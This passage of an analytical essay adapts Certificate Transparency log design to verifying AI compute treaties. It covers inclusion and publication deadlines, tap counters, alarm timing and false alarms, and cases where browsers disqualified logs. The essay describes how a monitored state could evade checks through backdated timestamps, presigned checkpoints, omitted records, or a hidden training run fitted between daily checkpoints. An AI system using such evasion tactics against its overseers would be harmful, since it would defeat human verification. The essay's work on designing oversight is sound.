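Ayer recommends that a log return no receipt until it has signed and stored a checkpoint that covers the record. The overloaded log then issues only 600 receipts a second. Other submitters wait, or get an error and try another log. Ayer calls this "natural back pressure" and says that such a log "fails safely". A crash can still delay submitters, but it can't make the log miss an inclusion deadline, because the log issues a receipt only after it has included the record.

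Some logs already work this way. Valsorda (2024), in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*, announced a design developed with Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority. Sunlight adds submissions to the tree once a second and only then returns receipts, so a submitter waits about 0.7 seconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. Let's Encrypt later decided to close its older logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, gives repeated missed deadlines at important logs as one reason and calls the slightly longer wait for a receipt worthwhile. The volume of certificates had also outgrown the old design. By 2025, Let's Encrypt was issuing more certificates in a day than had existed in 2013.

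Sunlight is less available because it runs on a single server and can't accept submissions while that server is down. Ben Laurie liked the design but warned of this, and also worried that many logs might fail together if they relied on the same storage provider. Valsorda replied that certificate authorities can submit to other logs in the meantime. Chrome considered the tradeoff worthwhile. In *sunlight*, a request to amend the design's specification, Joe DeBlasio of the Chrome team (jdeblasio) pointed out that logs often go down and usually recover fully, whereas a log that has dropped a promised certificate can't repair the damage.

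### Why Chrome's limit is one minute and not zero

In February 2025 Chrome announced that it would consider logs using Sunlight's interface, static-ct-api, from April. *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* (DeBlasio, 2025) set their maximum merge delay at one minute or less, compared with the conventional 24 hours.

Luke Valenta, an engineer on the mailing list, asked why the one-minute deadline wasn't zero. A receipt from one of these logs includes the record's position, so the log must already have placed the record in sequence. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt answered that a log can assign the position first and publish the files and the next checkpoint later. DeBlasio agreed, and added that even a log that merges immediately can't make a record visible everywhere at once, because caches and networks take time to update. The minute allows for the delay between adding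 a record and others being able to see it.

If a treaty set the deadline at zero, an honest verifier would find every record in breach, because every message takes some time to arrive. The parties would soon learn to ignore breaches, which would help anyone who later wanted to commit a real one.

### Can a checkpoint prove a missed deadline without a receipt?

If a log issues receipts only after adding the records, an outsider can rarely obtain a receipt for a record the log failed to add. In May 2026 this led to an argument about what counts as proof. Ayer had found entries with timestamps that implied a missed deadline in a log awaiting Chrome's approval. The operator replied that it had never returned receipts for them. Chrome's policy requires a log to add certificates on time only if it has issued receipts for them, so the operator's statement, if true, seemed to mean that the log had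 not broken the policy.

Ayer (2026), in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature*, argued that the signed checkpoint was enough. Set out premise by premise, the argument from the wording of the standard runs as follows:

1. The deadline applies to a record if the log has issued a receipt for it.
2. RFC 6962 defines the timestamp in each log entry as the timestamp of the corresponding receipt.
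3. An operator that signs a checkpoint covering an entry therefore asserts that the corresponding receipt exists.
4. The entries under this checkpoint show that the log added one of them later than its timestamp plus the maximum merge delay.
5. The checkpoint therefore proves a missed deadline, even if nobody outside has ever seen the receipt.

Premise 4 relies on the order of the entries, because an entry doesn't include the time at which the log added it. Suppose the limit is one minute, entry 61 has the timestamp 12:05, and entry 62 has the timestamp 12:03. The log can't have added entry 61 before accepting it at 12:05, and it added entry 62 after that, at least two minutes after accepting entry 62. (The real entries were numbers 58,472,861 and 58,472,862.) Timestamps that are slightly out of order prove nothing, because the standard doesn't require entries to be in order of time. If they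 are out of order by more than the limit, the log either added an entry late or signed a false timestamp.

Ayer also cited the danger of backdating. When Chrome stops trusting a certificate authority, it can still accept the authority's older certificates and refuse those whose earliest receipt falls after a cutoff date. The authority would then want a friendly log to issue a receipt with an earlier date. At present, anyone who reads the log's entries can spot a timestamp backdated by more than the maximum merge delay. If only a signed receipt counted as proof, the log could give the backdated receipt to the authority and a different one to everybody else, and investigators would probably never obtain the evidence. They could compare the entries with those in other logs, but Ayer considers that harder, less reliable and easier to dispute.

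Philippe Boneff replied the same day. He agreed that the timestamps were suspicious, but thought the deadline means something different for a log that adds records before issuing receipts. By the time anybody sees a receipt from such a log, the record should already be there, and if it can't be fetched, the log has an availability problem. Boneff also accepted part of premise 3, that a checkpoint covering a given number of entries amounts to a claim that the log can issue receipts for all of them. He didn't think the same reasoning extended to the timestamps. The entries suggested that the request for one certificate had reached the server long before the log put it in sequence, but not that the log had promised anything in the meantime. He asked whether Ayer had ever seen a checkpoint that covered the entry while the entry was unavailable, and whether he himself had missed something. He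 was wary of abolishing the deadline for these logs, though, because immediate availability worldwide is hard to guarantee.

Ayer and Boneff disagree about whether an entry's timestamp records a promise or merely the arrival of a request. Ayer's reading fits the wording of RFC 6962 better. Boneff has the stronger argument about harm, because if the operator really held back the receipts, nobody could have used them to pass off a hidden certificate. But outsiders have only the operator's word for that. A receipt that the log issues late with its original timestamp also looks exactly like a backdated one, so outsiders can't tell the harmless case from the one that worries Ayer. Ayer thought the delay was too short to justify rejecting this log and wanted only to avoid a bad precedent.

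The precedent matters more for a treaty, because a verifier will often have checkpoints but no receipts. The treaty could settle the point in advance by defining each record's timestamp as the moment the duty to log it began, and by accepting a signed checkpoint as proof of the timestamps of the records it covers.

### Starting the clock in a data center

Even with that definition, the monitored party supplies the timestamps. A state that logs its own training runs never has to issue a receipt, because no outsider is waiting for one. It can also give Monday's job a Wednesday timestamp, so a 24-hour deadline starts whenever the state chooses and does little to constrain it.

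Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy asks log operators to accept a special Google root certificate for compliance monitoring, which lets Google submit test certificates and time how long they take from submission to appear in the log. A verifier could similarly rent computing time and check that its own jobs appeared in the log. Like test certificates, this would detect slow or broken logging but not deliberate cheating.

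A better starting point is an event that the monitored party can't avoid if it uses the chips. The arrival of a hash from one of Cankaya's network taps would be such an event. The following scheme is an extension of that idea and not part of any published treaty draft. The tap gives each batch of hashes the next whole number and signs the number together with the batch. Every record in the activity log must cite the tap numbers it accounts for. Suppose the inclusion deadline is 24 hours, the verifier checks the log at noon on Wednesday, and the keeper has added three records to the eight already there:

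| Tap number | Batch reached the verifier | Record that cites it | Status at noon on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Tuesday 09:00 | Record 9 | Included |
| 42 | Tuesday 10:00 | Record 10 | Included |
| 43 | Tuesday 11:00 | None | One hour overdue |
| 44 | Tuesday 12:00 | Record 11 | Included |
| 45 | Tuesday 13:00 | None | Due in one hour |

The keeper's own numbers, 9, 10 and 11, have no gap even though a record is missing, because a keeper who leaves out a record can give its number to the next one. The verifier can still detect the omission from the tap numbers, because the keeper can't renumber batches that somebody else has signed. If the keeper later supplies a record for batch 43, the verifier can compare it with the hash it already holds, so the keeper can't use the extra time to invent different traffic.

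The numbers help even when a message is lost. If batch 43 had never reached the verifier, the jump from 42 to 44 would still show that it existed, and its deadline could be counted from noon on Tuesday, when batch 44 arrived. But the verifier would have no hash to check the late record against. If the last batch of the day were lost, no later number would reveal it, so the tap should send a number at regular intervals even when there is no traffic.

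If the tap uses each batch's hash to compute the next one, a missing batch breaks the chain even without a counter, but the verifier can't tell whether one batch is missing or fifty. A counter shows how many are missing, which any allowance for missing records would need. It also shouldn't worry a state that fears hidden signals in the tap's output, because both sides know the next number in advance, unlike an exact timestamp.

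A number proves that traffic passed the tap, but not whether that traffic belonged to a prohibited run. Traffic that goes around the tap gets no number. The counter also has to keep its count through a power failure, because restarting from 1 would make accurate records look contradictory.

With such a clock in place, a treaty could also adapt Ayer's remedy for overload, which is to withhold the receipt. The treaty would forbid any large job from starting until a checkpoint covers a record announcing it. If logging broke down, new jobs would wait, so the monitored party would lose computing time instead of the verifier losing evidence. The verifier could check compliance by comparing when the checkpoint and the job's first tap numbers arrived. Governments might well object to the expense, because a data center with a single log would leave thousands of chips idle until somebody repaired the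 log, whereas a certificate authority can switch to another one. A spare log on separate equipment would reduce that risk, provided the verifier received checkpoints from both. Jobs already running when the log failed would be harder to deal with, because the treaty would have to either interrupt them or let them continue unrecorded for a while.

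## The publication deadline for a checkpoint

The inclusion deadline limits how long a keeper can leave a record out of the log, but a verifier can't enforce it without new checkpoints. A treaty therefore also needs a publication deadline, the longest time allowed between one checkpoint reaching the verifiers and the next. If the limit is 24 hours and a checkpoint arrives at noon on Monday, the next is due by noon on Tuesday, even if the data center has run no jobs.

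### Publishing when nothing has happened

From the start, Laurie and colleagues required a Certificate Transparency log to produce, on demand, a checkpoint no older than its maximum merge delay. If nobody submits a certificate for that long, the log signs the same root again with a fresh timestamp. They thought such idle periods would be rare, but a data center could easily be idle for a day during maintenance.

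Under a publication deadline, a keeper with nothing new to publish must still sign a statement that the log hasn't grown, or it misses the deadline. It therefore can't excuse a week of silence by saying afterwards that it had nothing to report. If each checkpoint also has a running number, the keeper's own signatures can prove a breach. Suppose checkpoint 40 is dated Monday noon and checkpoint 41 is dated Tuesday 15:00. Anyone who holds both can see that the keeper exceeded a 24-hour limit. The keeper can avoid this by backdating checkpoint 41, and then the verifiers' only evidence of the delay is their own record of when it arrived.

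A keeper can also sign checkpoints too early. It knows what the checkpoints of an idle log will contain, so on Monday it could sign a week's worth with later dates and have a machine send one each day. They would arrive on time even though nobody was updating the log. Sigsum's *Timestamp reflections* (2022), a design note from a project that builds public logs of software signatures, describes a test that doesn't depend on the log's clock. A monitor regularly submits its own entry and checks that the next checkpoint covers it. If a treaty verifier put a fresh random number in each entry, the keeper couldn't have signed that checkpoint before receiving the number. The test shows that the checkpoint is recent, but not that the log is complete. Every monitor needs permission to write to the log, which is a drawback for Sigsum but would matter less in a treaty with a handful of verifiers.

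Even specialists can easily overlook a deadline for idle logs. In January 2026 Filippo Valsorda, who designed Sunlight, was closing the log Tuscolo2025h2 because the certificates it covered had expired. The log stopped signing checkpoints on January 13 and went offline on January 19, while Chrome still listed it as usable. Andrew Ayer objected that monitors following Chrome's list would raise alarms. Valsorda put the log back online, but in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026) he asked why nobody's alarm had gone off six days earlier, when the checkpoints stopped. He pointed out that a checkpoint older than the maximum merge delay breaks RFC 6962 "as much as being offline". Google's measurements had given the log 100% uptime.

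Ayer answered that his own monitor doesn't raise an alarm for an old checkpoint, and guessed that no monitor still running does. He reasoned that an old checkpoint most likely means the log has stopped growing, because a malicious operator would just update the date. If a monitor can't reach the log at all, though, the log may be growing undetected.

That reasoning is sensible for certificates but weaker for a treaty in which each checkpoint declares the log complete. A keeper that signs a checkpoint with a new date can be held to that declaration, while one that lets its last checkpoint go stale has committed to nothing about the days since. Verifiers should therefore raise an alarm for a stale checkpoint as they would for a lost connection.

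The duty to publish also has to end, or every closed data center would set off alarms forever. Under the IETF's revision of the standard, a log that is shutting down issues a final checkpoint, after which the operator can destroy the signing key. Tuscolo2025h2 had published its final checkpoint, but there was no agreed date on which Chrome would stop expecting more. Joe DeBlasio told Valsorda that a log must keep running for as long as Chrome lists it as usable, and that Chrome was working on software to change a log's status automatically a week after its period ends. In a treaty, the duty should end only when the verifier has confirmed that the chips are gone, because otherwise a party could escape it by announcing that a site had closed.

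### From a hidden run to an alarm

How long should the deadline be? Suppose the keeper starts a prohibited run and leaves it out of the log. In the worst case, the delay before anyone raises an alarm has four parts:

```
time to alarm = inclusion deadline + publication interval
                + grace period + checking time
```

The keeper must cover the record with a signed checkpoint by the inclusion deadline. An honest keeper might sign at the last minute, just after sending its scheduled checkpoint, so the verifier can't call the record missing until the next scheduled checkpoint is due. The grace period allows for slow networks and short faults. The verifier also needs checking time to compare the log with other evidence, such as hashes from a network tap, and notice that something is missing.

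With illustrative values of 24 hours, 24 hours, 6 hours and 12 hours, the alarm comes after 66 hours. Changing the treaty's wording so that a record counts as included only when the covering checkpoint reaches the verifier, as the previous section recommended, removes the publication interval and reduces the total to 42 hours.

A verifier can detect a keeper's silence sooner than an omitted record, because it doesn't need to examine any records to see that nothing has arrived. It can raise an alarm once the publication interval and the grace period have passed, which takes 30 hours with the same values. If the interval, grace period and inclusion deadline are all one hour and checking still takes 12, the alarm comes after 2 hours for silence and 15 hours for an omitted record. Shortening the publication deadline therefore helps most against silence, since the verifier's checking speed soon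 limits how quickly it can detect an omission.

Checking can be slow. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the operator shows that its declared jobs match the hashed traffic only when the verifier later asks, so the verifier would have to allow time for the request and the reply. Monitors can also lack resources. In the discussion of Valsorda's log, Kurt Roeckx said he was still processing some logs from 2025 and would probably stop because he couldn't keep up with the resources he had. Valsorda considered even a few hours' lag in a monitor a severe problem.

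An alarm is useful for prevention only if there is time to act on it:

```
time to alarm + time to respond < time to complete the prohibited act
```

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear inspectors have worked with this inequality for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary starts from the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. It says that detection time should roughly correspond to conversion time, and it sets the following goals for detecting a sudden diversion:

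| Material | Estimated conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, not irradiated | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The top row doesn't satisfy the inequality. A state could divert plutonium metal and make it into weapon parts in ten days, and inspectors who discovered this a month after the diversion would still have met their goal. The conversion time leaves out transporting the material and assembling the weapon, so the real margin is somewhat better than the table shows. Still, the goals were targets for planning inspections and didn't guarantee prevention.

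The goals also varied by state, because the IAEA could allow more time once it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition keeps the conversion times, but its definitions no longer include the three fixed goals. The IAEA now plans the frequency and intensity of its checks separately for each state.

The conversion times are based on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built its secret conversion plant and rehearsed the process with dummy material. AI treaty drafters could likewise assume that a developer has already written the code, gathered the data and tested everything on a small scale before a training run. The remaining time would then be only what the chips need to run the training.

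### How much computation fits into a gap

Assume that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 at a precision commonly used for training, and that a real run achieves 40% of that. Both figures are assumptions for the sake of the example. A site with 10,000 chips then performs:

```
10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

10^22 FLOP:   10^22 / (4 × 10^18) =   2,500 seconds, about 42 minutes
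10^24 FLOP:   10^24 / (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, about 2.9 days
```

These totals are the two thresholds in the MIRI draft. The same calculation for other sites gives:

| Chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 5.5 × 10^20 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 hours | 29 days | 3.5 × 10^22 |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.9 days | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 6.9 hours | 3.5 × 10^24 |

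Scher and colleagues would allow clusters no larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Daily checkpoints would be more than frequent enough for a site of that size.

A daily checkpoint would be far too slow for the largest site. With 100,000 chips, a developer could start just after Monday's checkpoint, pass the upper limit before the evening, and finish more than three times the permitted computation before Tuesday's checkpoint was due. The total is close to what DeepSeek-R1 took. The keeper would have to omit the run from the log or misdescribe it, but could still meet every deadline. With 10,000 chips, a day's computation stays below the upper limit but is 35 times the level at which the draft requires approval and monitoring.

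The 66-hour alarm is barely adequate even for 10,000 chips. The run takes a little over 69 hours, so governments would have about three and a half hours to respond. The faster settings, with an alarm after 15 hours, would leave more than two days. With 100,000 chips, both alarms would come too late, since the run would have ended eight hours before the faster one. At that scale a treaty has to rely on a safeguard that applies before the run starts, such as the rule suggested earlier that no large job can start until a checkpoint covers a record announcing it.

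Several assumptions drive these results:

- **Speed.** If the chips achieved 50% of their rated speed, the figure Scher and colleagues use to estimate training costs, 10,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days instead of 2.9. If they were also five times as fast, they would need about 11 hours.
- **Starting point.** The table assumes that the hidden run starts from zero. A developer with approval for a run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP could complete it openly and then need only 10^23 more, which takes 10,000 chips about seven hours.
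- **Undivided use.** Every chip is supposed to work on the same run. A commercial data center would have to turn away its customers, who would probably notice.
- **The threshold.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the parties lowered the limit to match, it would be a ninth as high after two years, and 10,000 chips would reach it in under eight hours.

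A deadline fixed in hours would therefore go out of date. The parties could instead set it as a fraction of the time a site's declared chips would need to reach the upper limit. If the fraction were one tenth, for example, a site with 1,000 chips would publish about every three days, one with 10,000 about every seven hours, and one with 100,000 about every 42 minutes. The interval would shorten automatically when the operator installed more chips or the parties lowered the limit.

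Whether a day's delay matters also depends on what the treaty is supposed to prevent. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), the prohibited act is a secret program to catch up with a paused rival, which takes months. Gan models an agreement in which two countries stop advancing AI while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A country that starts six months behind and secretly resumes development at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits until month 24, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has more computing power and its rival hasn't advanced. In the example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after month 18.9, when the time left to respond is too short for affordable monitoring to deter cheating. The figures come from assumed payoffs and an illustrative scenario, so the trend toward faster catch-up is more informative than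 the specific dates.

A 66-hour delay is less than 2% of the 5.74 months available. So a daily checkpoint could give good warning of a long secret program and still be useless for stopping one run above a threshold. Drafters who want only the warning can accept a much longer deadline, but in Gan's model the other country's response also takes up part of those months.

### Short intervals and false alarms

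If shorter is safer, why not demand a checkpoint every minute? Each checkpoint is another message that can go astray. Suppose a site sends one every hour and each has an independent 0.1% chance of getting lost. A year has 8,760 hours, so the verifier would expect:

```
single misses per year:   8,760 × 0.001          = about 9
two in a row per year:    8,760 × 0.001 × 0.001  = about 0.009
```

The second figure means about once in 114 years. A verifier that waits for a second miss before raising an alarm would avoid nearly all false alarms and would delay the alarm by only an hour, the grace period in the formula. With 100 such sites, it would see nearly 900 single misses a year but only about one double miss. Checkpoints every five minutes would produce 105 single misses per site a year, and a double miss about every nine and a half years.

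The tolerable error rate depends on how often the verifier checks. The IAEA usually sets the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less when it tests whether nuclear material is missing. For an hourly checkpoint, 5% would mean 438 false alarms a year at every site, and the staff would soon stop looking at them. Ayer had this danger in mind when he asked Valsorda to put his log back online. No certificate was at risk, but needless alarms would "blunt the security value" of the real ones.

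The figure of 114 years holds only if checkpoint losses are independent. Faults at a data center tend to cluster, because whatever stopped one checkpoint is often still there an hour later. A site whose only fault all year is a nine-hour power failure misses nine checkpoints, the same number as before, so its average rate of loss is still about 0.1%, but all nine are consecutive. If losses were independent, the chance of that would be one in 10^27 for any given stretch of nine hours, yet a single ordinary power failure is enough to cause it.

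In a less extreme case, the average loss is still 0.1%, but a site that misses one checkpoint has a 50% chance of missing the next. The site would then have about four gaps a year, two of them at least two checkpoints long, and a gap of six or more about every seven years. If the treaty were written on the assumption that an honest party would practically never miss two checkpoints in a row, this party would be wrongly accused about twice a year.

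Gaps also cluster across sites. A storm or a cut cable can stop logs arriving from a whole region, and a fault in the verifier's own receiving equipment would make every data center in the world seem to stop reporting at once. Before relying on any such calculation, the parties should run the system for some months without attaching consequences to gaps. They should record how long the gaps last and which sites fail together, because they can't work out either from an average loss rate.

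Better equipment can break up some of the clusters. A checkpoint is only a few hundred bytes, so the operator could send it by satellite as well as by cable. The computer that signs it uses a tiny fraction of the power the chips use and could run for days on a battery. When the power fails, the chips stop and the log stops growing, but the signing computer can keep sending the same root with new dates. A power failure would then no longer explain a missing checkpoint.

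### What frequent checkpoints reveal

A government might object that checkpoints reveal too much even if nobody opens a record. Each checkpoint states how many records the log contains. If the total is 5,000 at noon, 5,010 at one o'clock and 5,900 at two, a rival learns that something started after one. A year of hourly totals could show working hours, maintenance days and perhaps the rush before a new model. Daily totals show much less. Daley regards this as a general problem for AI verification, because more assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and limiting the exposure leaves some uncertainty.

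Part of the answer is for the keeper to publish on a fixed schedule, such as every hour. If it publishes whenever it finishes a batch of records, the publication times reveal how busy the site is. Sigsum (2021) sets a single five-minute interval for all its logs instead of letting each operator pick one. The IETF's revision limits how many checkpoints a log can sign in a given period, but it does so to protect the people who read the log. A log that signed a new checkpoint for every request could give each reader a unique one and use it to recognise them later. A treaty that required one numbered checkpoint per time slot, identical for all recipients, would prevent this too. Rounding each checkpoint's timestamp to the scheduled hour would also stop anyone from hiding a message in the milliseconds.

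Messages of constant size also help, since a longer consistency proof can hint at how the log has grown. But the stated number of records would still reveal its growth, so the log has to grow at a constant rate. The keeper could add exactly 100 records every hour and fill the unused places with blanks, which can't be told apart from real records by their hashes if both contain enough random data. The log would then gain 876,000 records a year, few enough to keep inclusion proofs short. If 130 jobs started in one hour, 30 of their records would have to wait for the next checkpoint, so the drafters would need to choose a number high enough for the busiest hours or allow for the wait in the inclusion deadline.

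Padding creates a new source of the uncertainty Daley describes. A padded log never looks idle, so the verifier can no longer tell from an unchanged root that the site has stopped work. It would have to ask the keeper to open a random sample of records to confirm that the blanks are blank. Padding doesn't hide a missing checkpoint, so an operator that wants to keep its outages private has its own reason to pay for the battery and the satellite link.

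## Disqualification of failing Certificate Transparency logs

A deadline has little effect unless missing it has consequences. In Certificate Transparency, the heaviest consequence is disqualification, a browser's decision to stop relying on a log. Over about a decade, browser makers have usually tolerated late records but disqualified logs that lost records. This practice is hard to copy in a treaty because it depends on browsers being able to drop a log with little harm to themselves.

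### What happens to a disqualified log

Google Chrome puts every log in one of six states:

| State | Meaning | Do the log's receipts count? |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The operator has applied and Chrome is testing the log | No |
| Qualified | Chrome has added the log to its list | Yes |
| Usable | Every copy of Chrome that enforces the logging rules now knows the log | Yes |
| ReadOnly | The log takes no new certificates but still answers requests | Yes |
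| Retired | Chrome no longer relies on the log for new receipts | Older ones, in part |
| Rejected | The log failed its test, or all its certificates have expired | No |

A log that has broken the rules is usually marked "Retired." Chrome doesn't use "Rejected" as a harsher punishment, although it sounds worse.

Suppose a bank's certificate dates from February, needs two receipts, and contains one from log A and one from log B. Chrome retires log A on April 14. The certificate still works in May because log A's receipt is older than the retirement and so counts towards the required two, while log B supplies the one receipt that must come from a log in good standing when the browser checks. A new certificate issued in May with receipts from the same two logs doesn't work, because log A's new receipt doesn't count. If Chrome later retires log B as well, the February certificate also stops working.

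*How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* points out that this is much milder than what happens to a distrusted certificate authority, whose key browsers remove altogether. In 2020 browsers merely retired a log even though its private key had leaked and anyone holding it could have forged receipts. Ayer explains that browsers require extra receipts mainly so that certificate authorities keep spares. Seven logs had failed before the flipped bit ruined Yeti 2022, and web users noticed none of those failures.

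Once a log is retired, Chrome no longer expects its operator to keep it running, and encourages the operator to shut it down and delete the key.

### How much downtime the browsers allow

Chrome requires each log to be available 99% of the time. It used to measure this only on the endpoint from which anyone can fetch the latest checkpoint, so a log could refuse every request for its entries and still score 100%. In *Announcing new availability monitoring and requirements for logs trusted by Chrome*, Ibarra Lopez (2023) said the team would start testing the other endpoints too, including those for submitting certificates and downloading entries. A log that fell below 99% on any endpoint would be out of compliance.

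The new rule took effect on March 31, 2024. Chrome calculates availability over 90 days, so each endpoint can be down for 21.6 hours in that period. The rule covers seven endpoints, so a log whose endpoints failed one after another could be partly unavailable for 151 hours, more than six days, and still comply.

Many operators found even this difficult. In a follow-up notice, Carlos Ibarra Lopez acknowledged that operators were struggling to keep several logs available, and said that Chrome wouldn't act on existing problems unless they got worse. New logs had to comply from the start.

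Apple uses the same log state names and merge delay limits as Chrome. It also requires 99% uptime, "as measured by Apple", but its published rules don't specify a measuring period or mention separate endpoints. Chrome publishes its availability figures, so an operator can check its log against the requirement.

Neither Apple nor Google has committed to a fixed penalty. Apple can retire a log at its discretion, and Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows removal "at any time, and for any reason". Certificate authorities want their certificates to work on iPhones as well as in Chrome, so in practice a log needs both companies' approval.

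### Which failures end a log

Of the 23 failures that Ayer counted between 2016 and 2025, 16 were fatal to the log and seven were not:

| Failure | Fatal | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Promised record never added | 6 | 0 |
| Inclusion deadline missed | 0 | 5 |
| Outage of several days | 3 | 2 |
| Conflicting checkpoints | 4 | 0 |
| Data loss | 1 | 0 |
| Inconsistent entry | 1 | 0 |
| Stolen or leaked private key | 1 | 0 |

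The count is of incidents, and one incident can involve several logs. An outage in 2023 that went on for weeks affected three.

The difference between the first two rows is reasonable. Once a late record arrives, monitors can check it and the operator has kept its promise, though late. A lost record leaves a valid receipt for a certificate that no monitor will ever find in that log. Outages fall in between, presumably because a log that comes back intact has done less harm than one that never returns.

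All four cases of conflicting checkpoints led to disqualification, but Ayer traces at least three of them to carelessness. In 2016 an operator used a live log's key for a test log, in 2017 another botched a database recovery, and in 2020 a test log wrote to a live system. Ayer lists no case of deliberate concealment, although four of the 23 causes are unknown. Operators of certificate logs have little to gain from hiding records, so the count is better evidence of how often logs fail under honest operators than of how often a government would cheat.

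### Aviator, 2016

Google's Aviator log normally added a certificate about an hour and a half after accepting it. Hadfield (2016), writing for the team that ran the log, reported in *Google Aviator incident under investigation* that this delay rose to 26.2 hours over three days in October, exceeding the 24-hour limit. A few busy clients had submitted certificates faster than the log could add them, and its protection against flooding hadn't switched on in time. On October 16, engineers closed the log to some submissions for an hour and to others for almost five hours, without announcing it. Five signing runs in a row still left certificates overdue.

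The Chrome team now had to judge a log run by another team at Google. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome asked the policy mailing list what to do. He wrote that removing Aviator would dispel any suspicion that Google favoured its own logs, but that the log had eventually added every certificate, so none could have stayed hidden for more than 2.2 hours beyond the limit.

Brian Smith wanted to remove Aviator. He argued that the 24-hour limit already allowed plenty of time for accidents. If Chrome couldn't manage without Aviator, he said, the log had become "too big to fail", and it would be better to find that out before logging became compulsory. Rob Stradling of Comodo, a certificate authority, feared that removal would discourage other organisations from running logs, and asked who could comply if Google couldn't. Tom Ritter suggested giving a log two or perhaps three strikes for running late, but removing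 it the first time a bug made it leave out promised certificates until somebody noticed. Ayer's count, nine years later, fits that suggestion quite well.

Ben Laurie objected to the rules because a log that receives more certificates than it can add must either fall behind or turn submitters away, and he thought both were violations. Sleevi replied that turning submitters away counts as downtime, and that Chrome allows 1% downtime.

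On November 14, Sleevi (2016) announced in *Concluding the Aviator Discussion* that Chrome wouldn't disqualify a log for one such incident, noting that it had not disqualified logs run by Venafi, DigiCert or Symantec for comparable problems. Because some people would see favouritism anyway, the team that ran Aviator had agreed to freeze it. The log took no new certificates from December 1, but its existing receipts still counted in full. The operators would publish a final checkpoint, and Chrome would disqualify the log immediately if a receipt turned up for a certificate that the checkpoint didn't cover.

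### DigiCert, 2025

DigiCert's failure was longer and much worse. Its own account, in a thread started by Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, gives these dates:

- **March 3.** Several logs begin to slow down. DigiCert has set its alert thresholds too high for anyone to react.
- **March 17.** Google emails DigiCert about missed inclusion deadlines.
- **March 18.** The operations team hears of the email 19 hours after it was sent. That evening it reports that it has found no major problem.
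- **March 19–26.** Two logs, Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1, crash repeatedly. Staff restart them each time.
- **March 27.** Chrome asks DigiCert to stop both logs from accepting certificates. The database behind a third log, Nessie2025, starts failing constantly.
- **March 31.** After days of missed deadlines, Chrome calls for the retirement of Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1. DigiCert agrees, and recommends retiring Nessie2025 too.

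New entries had been arriving at two to two and a half times the earlier rate. Nessie2025's database could handle 10,000 read and write operations a second but needed to handle at least 20,000. Some alerts reached DigiCert's staff in late March, but nobody acted on those for Nessie2025 until March 31. The company blamed the delay on alert fatigue, gaps in training and uncertainty about who was supposed to respond.

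Chrome's notices list four DigiCert logs that it retired that year:

| Log | Date of notice | New receipts worthless from | Chrome's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyvern2025h1 | March 31 | April 14 | Promised certificates not yet included |
| Sphinx2025h1 | March 31 | April 14 | Promised certificates not yet included |
| Nessie2025 | April 1 | April 15 | Submissions lost in an overloaded database |
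| Yeti2025 | July 9 | July 24 | Unrecoverable errors |

These dates don't fully match Ayer's count. DigiCert says that it missed deadlines by several days and then lost the logs, but Ayer lists three missed deadlines in 2025 and marks them all as survived. Nessie2025 does fit the count. DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* that the log had dropped certificates, so it belongs with the lost records, and Ayer lists one such failure for 2025.

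Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 are harder to classify. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that the two logs had stopped accepting public certificates four days earlier, but Chrome was still finding many certificates that they had promised to add and hadn't. Those certificates were at least three days overdue but might still have appeared in the logs later. Ayer's slides don't name the logs, so they may treat all three DigiCert logs as a single case of lost records, or count these two as an outage.

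At least two of the missed deadlines that Ayer marks as survived were probably those of Sectigo, another certificate authority. On February 3, DeBlasio (2025) reported in *Sabre2025h1 MMD violations* that Sectigo's log had failed to add several hundred test and real certificates on time. Sectigo blocked new submissions about six and a half hours later, cleared the backlog by February 5, and reopened the log. Sabre2025h1 exceeded its limit again for about 28 hours in late March, and again was not disqualified.

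The claim that logs can survive missed deadlines may therefore partly reflect how people label failures afterwards. They call records late if the log eventually catches up and lost if it never does, although nobody could have told the two cases apart on the first day. Sectigo closed its log to new certificates within hours of the warning. DigiCert took ten days, and the backlog kept growing in the meantime.

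### A limit on downtime without zero tolerance

In the Aviator decision, Sleevi justified limits on downtime by writing that downtime "was a way to hide mistakes". An operator that has lost a certificate can go offline while it looks for a repair or, if it is dishonest, an excuse. In the same message, he called a zero-tolerance policy "unacceptably prescriptive at this point in time", because the added risk of running a log would outweigh the benefit to users.

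The two statements are compatible because the limit determines how much downtime breaks the rules, and Chrome decides separately what to do about a breach. A single breach needn't disqualify a log, but the operator can't deny that the breach happened.

Chrome's description of its log states seems stricter. It says that Chrome can't distinguish intentional from accidental non-compliance, so it treats such problems as having the "highest possible severity", which means retirement. But this applies only to a serious or sustained pattern of problems, so Chrome still has to judge what is serious. It can base that judgement on what it can observe, such as whether records are late or lost, whether the failure recurs, and what the operator says about it.

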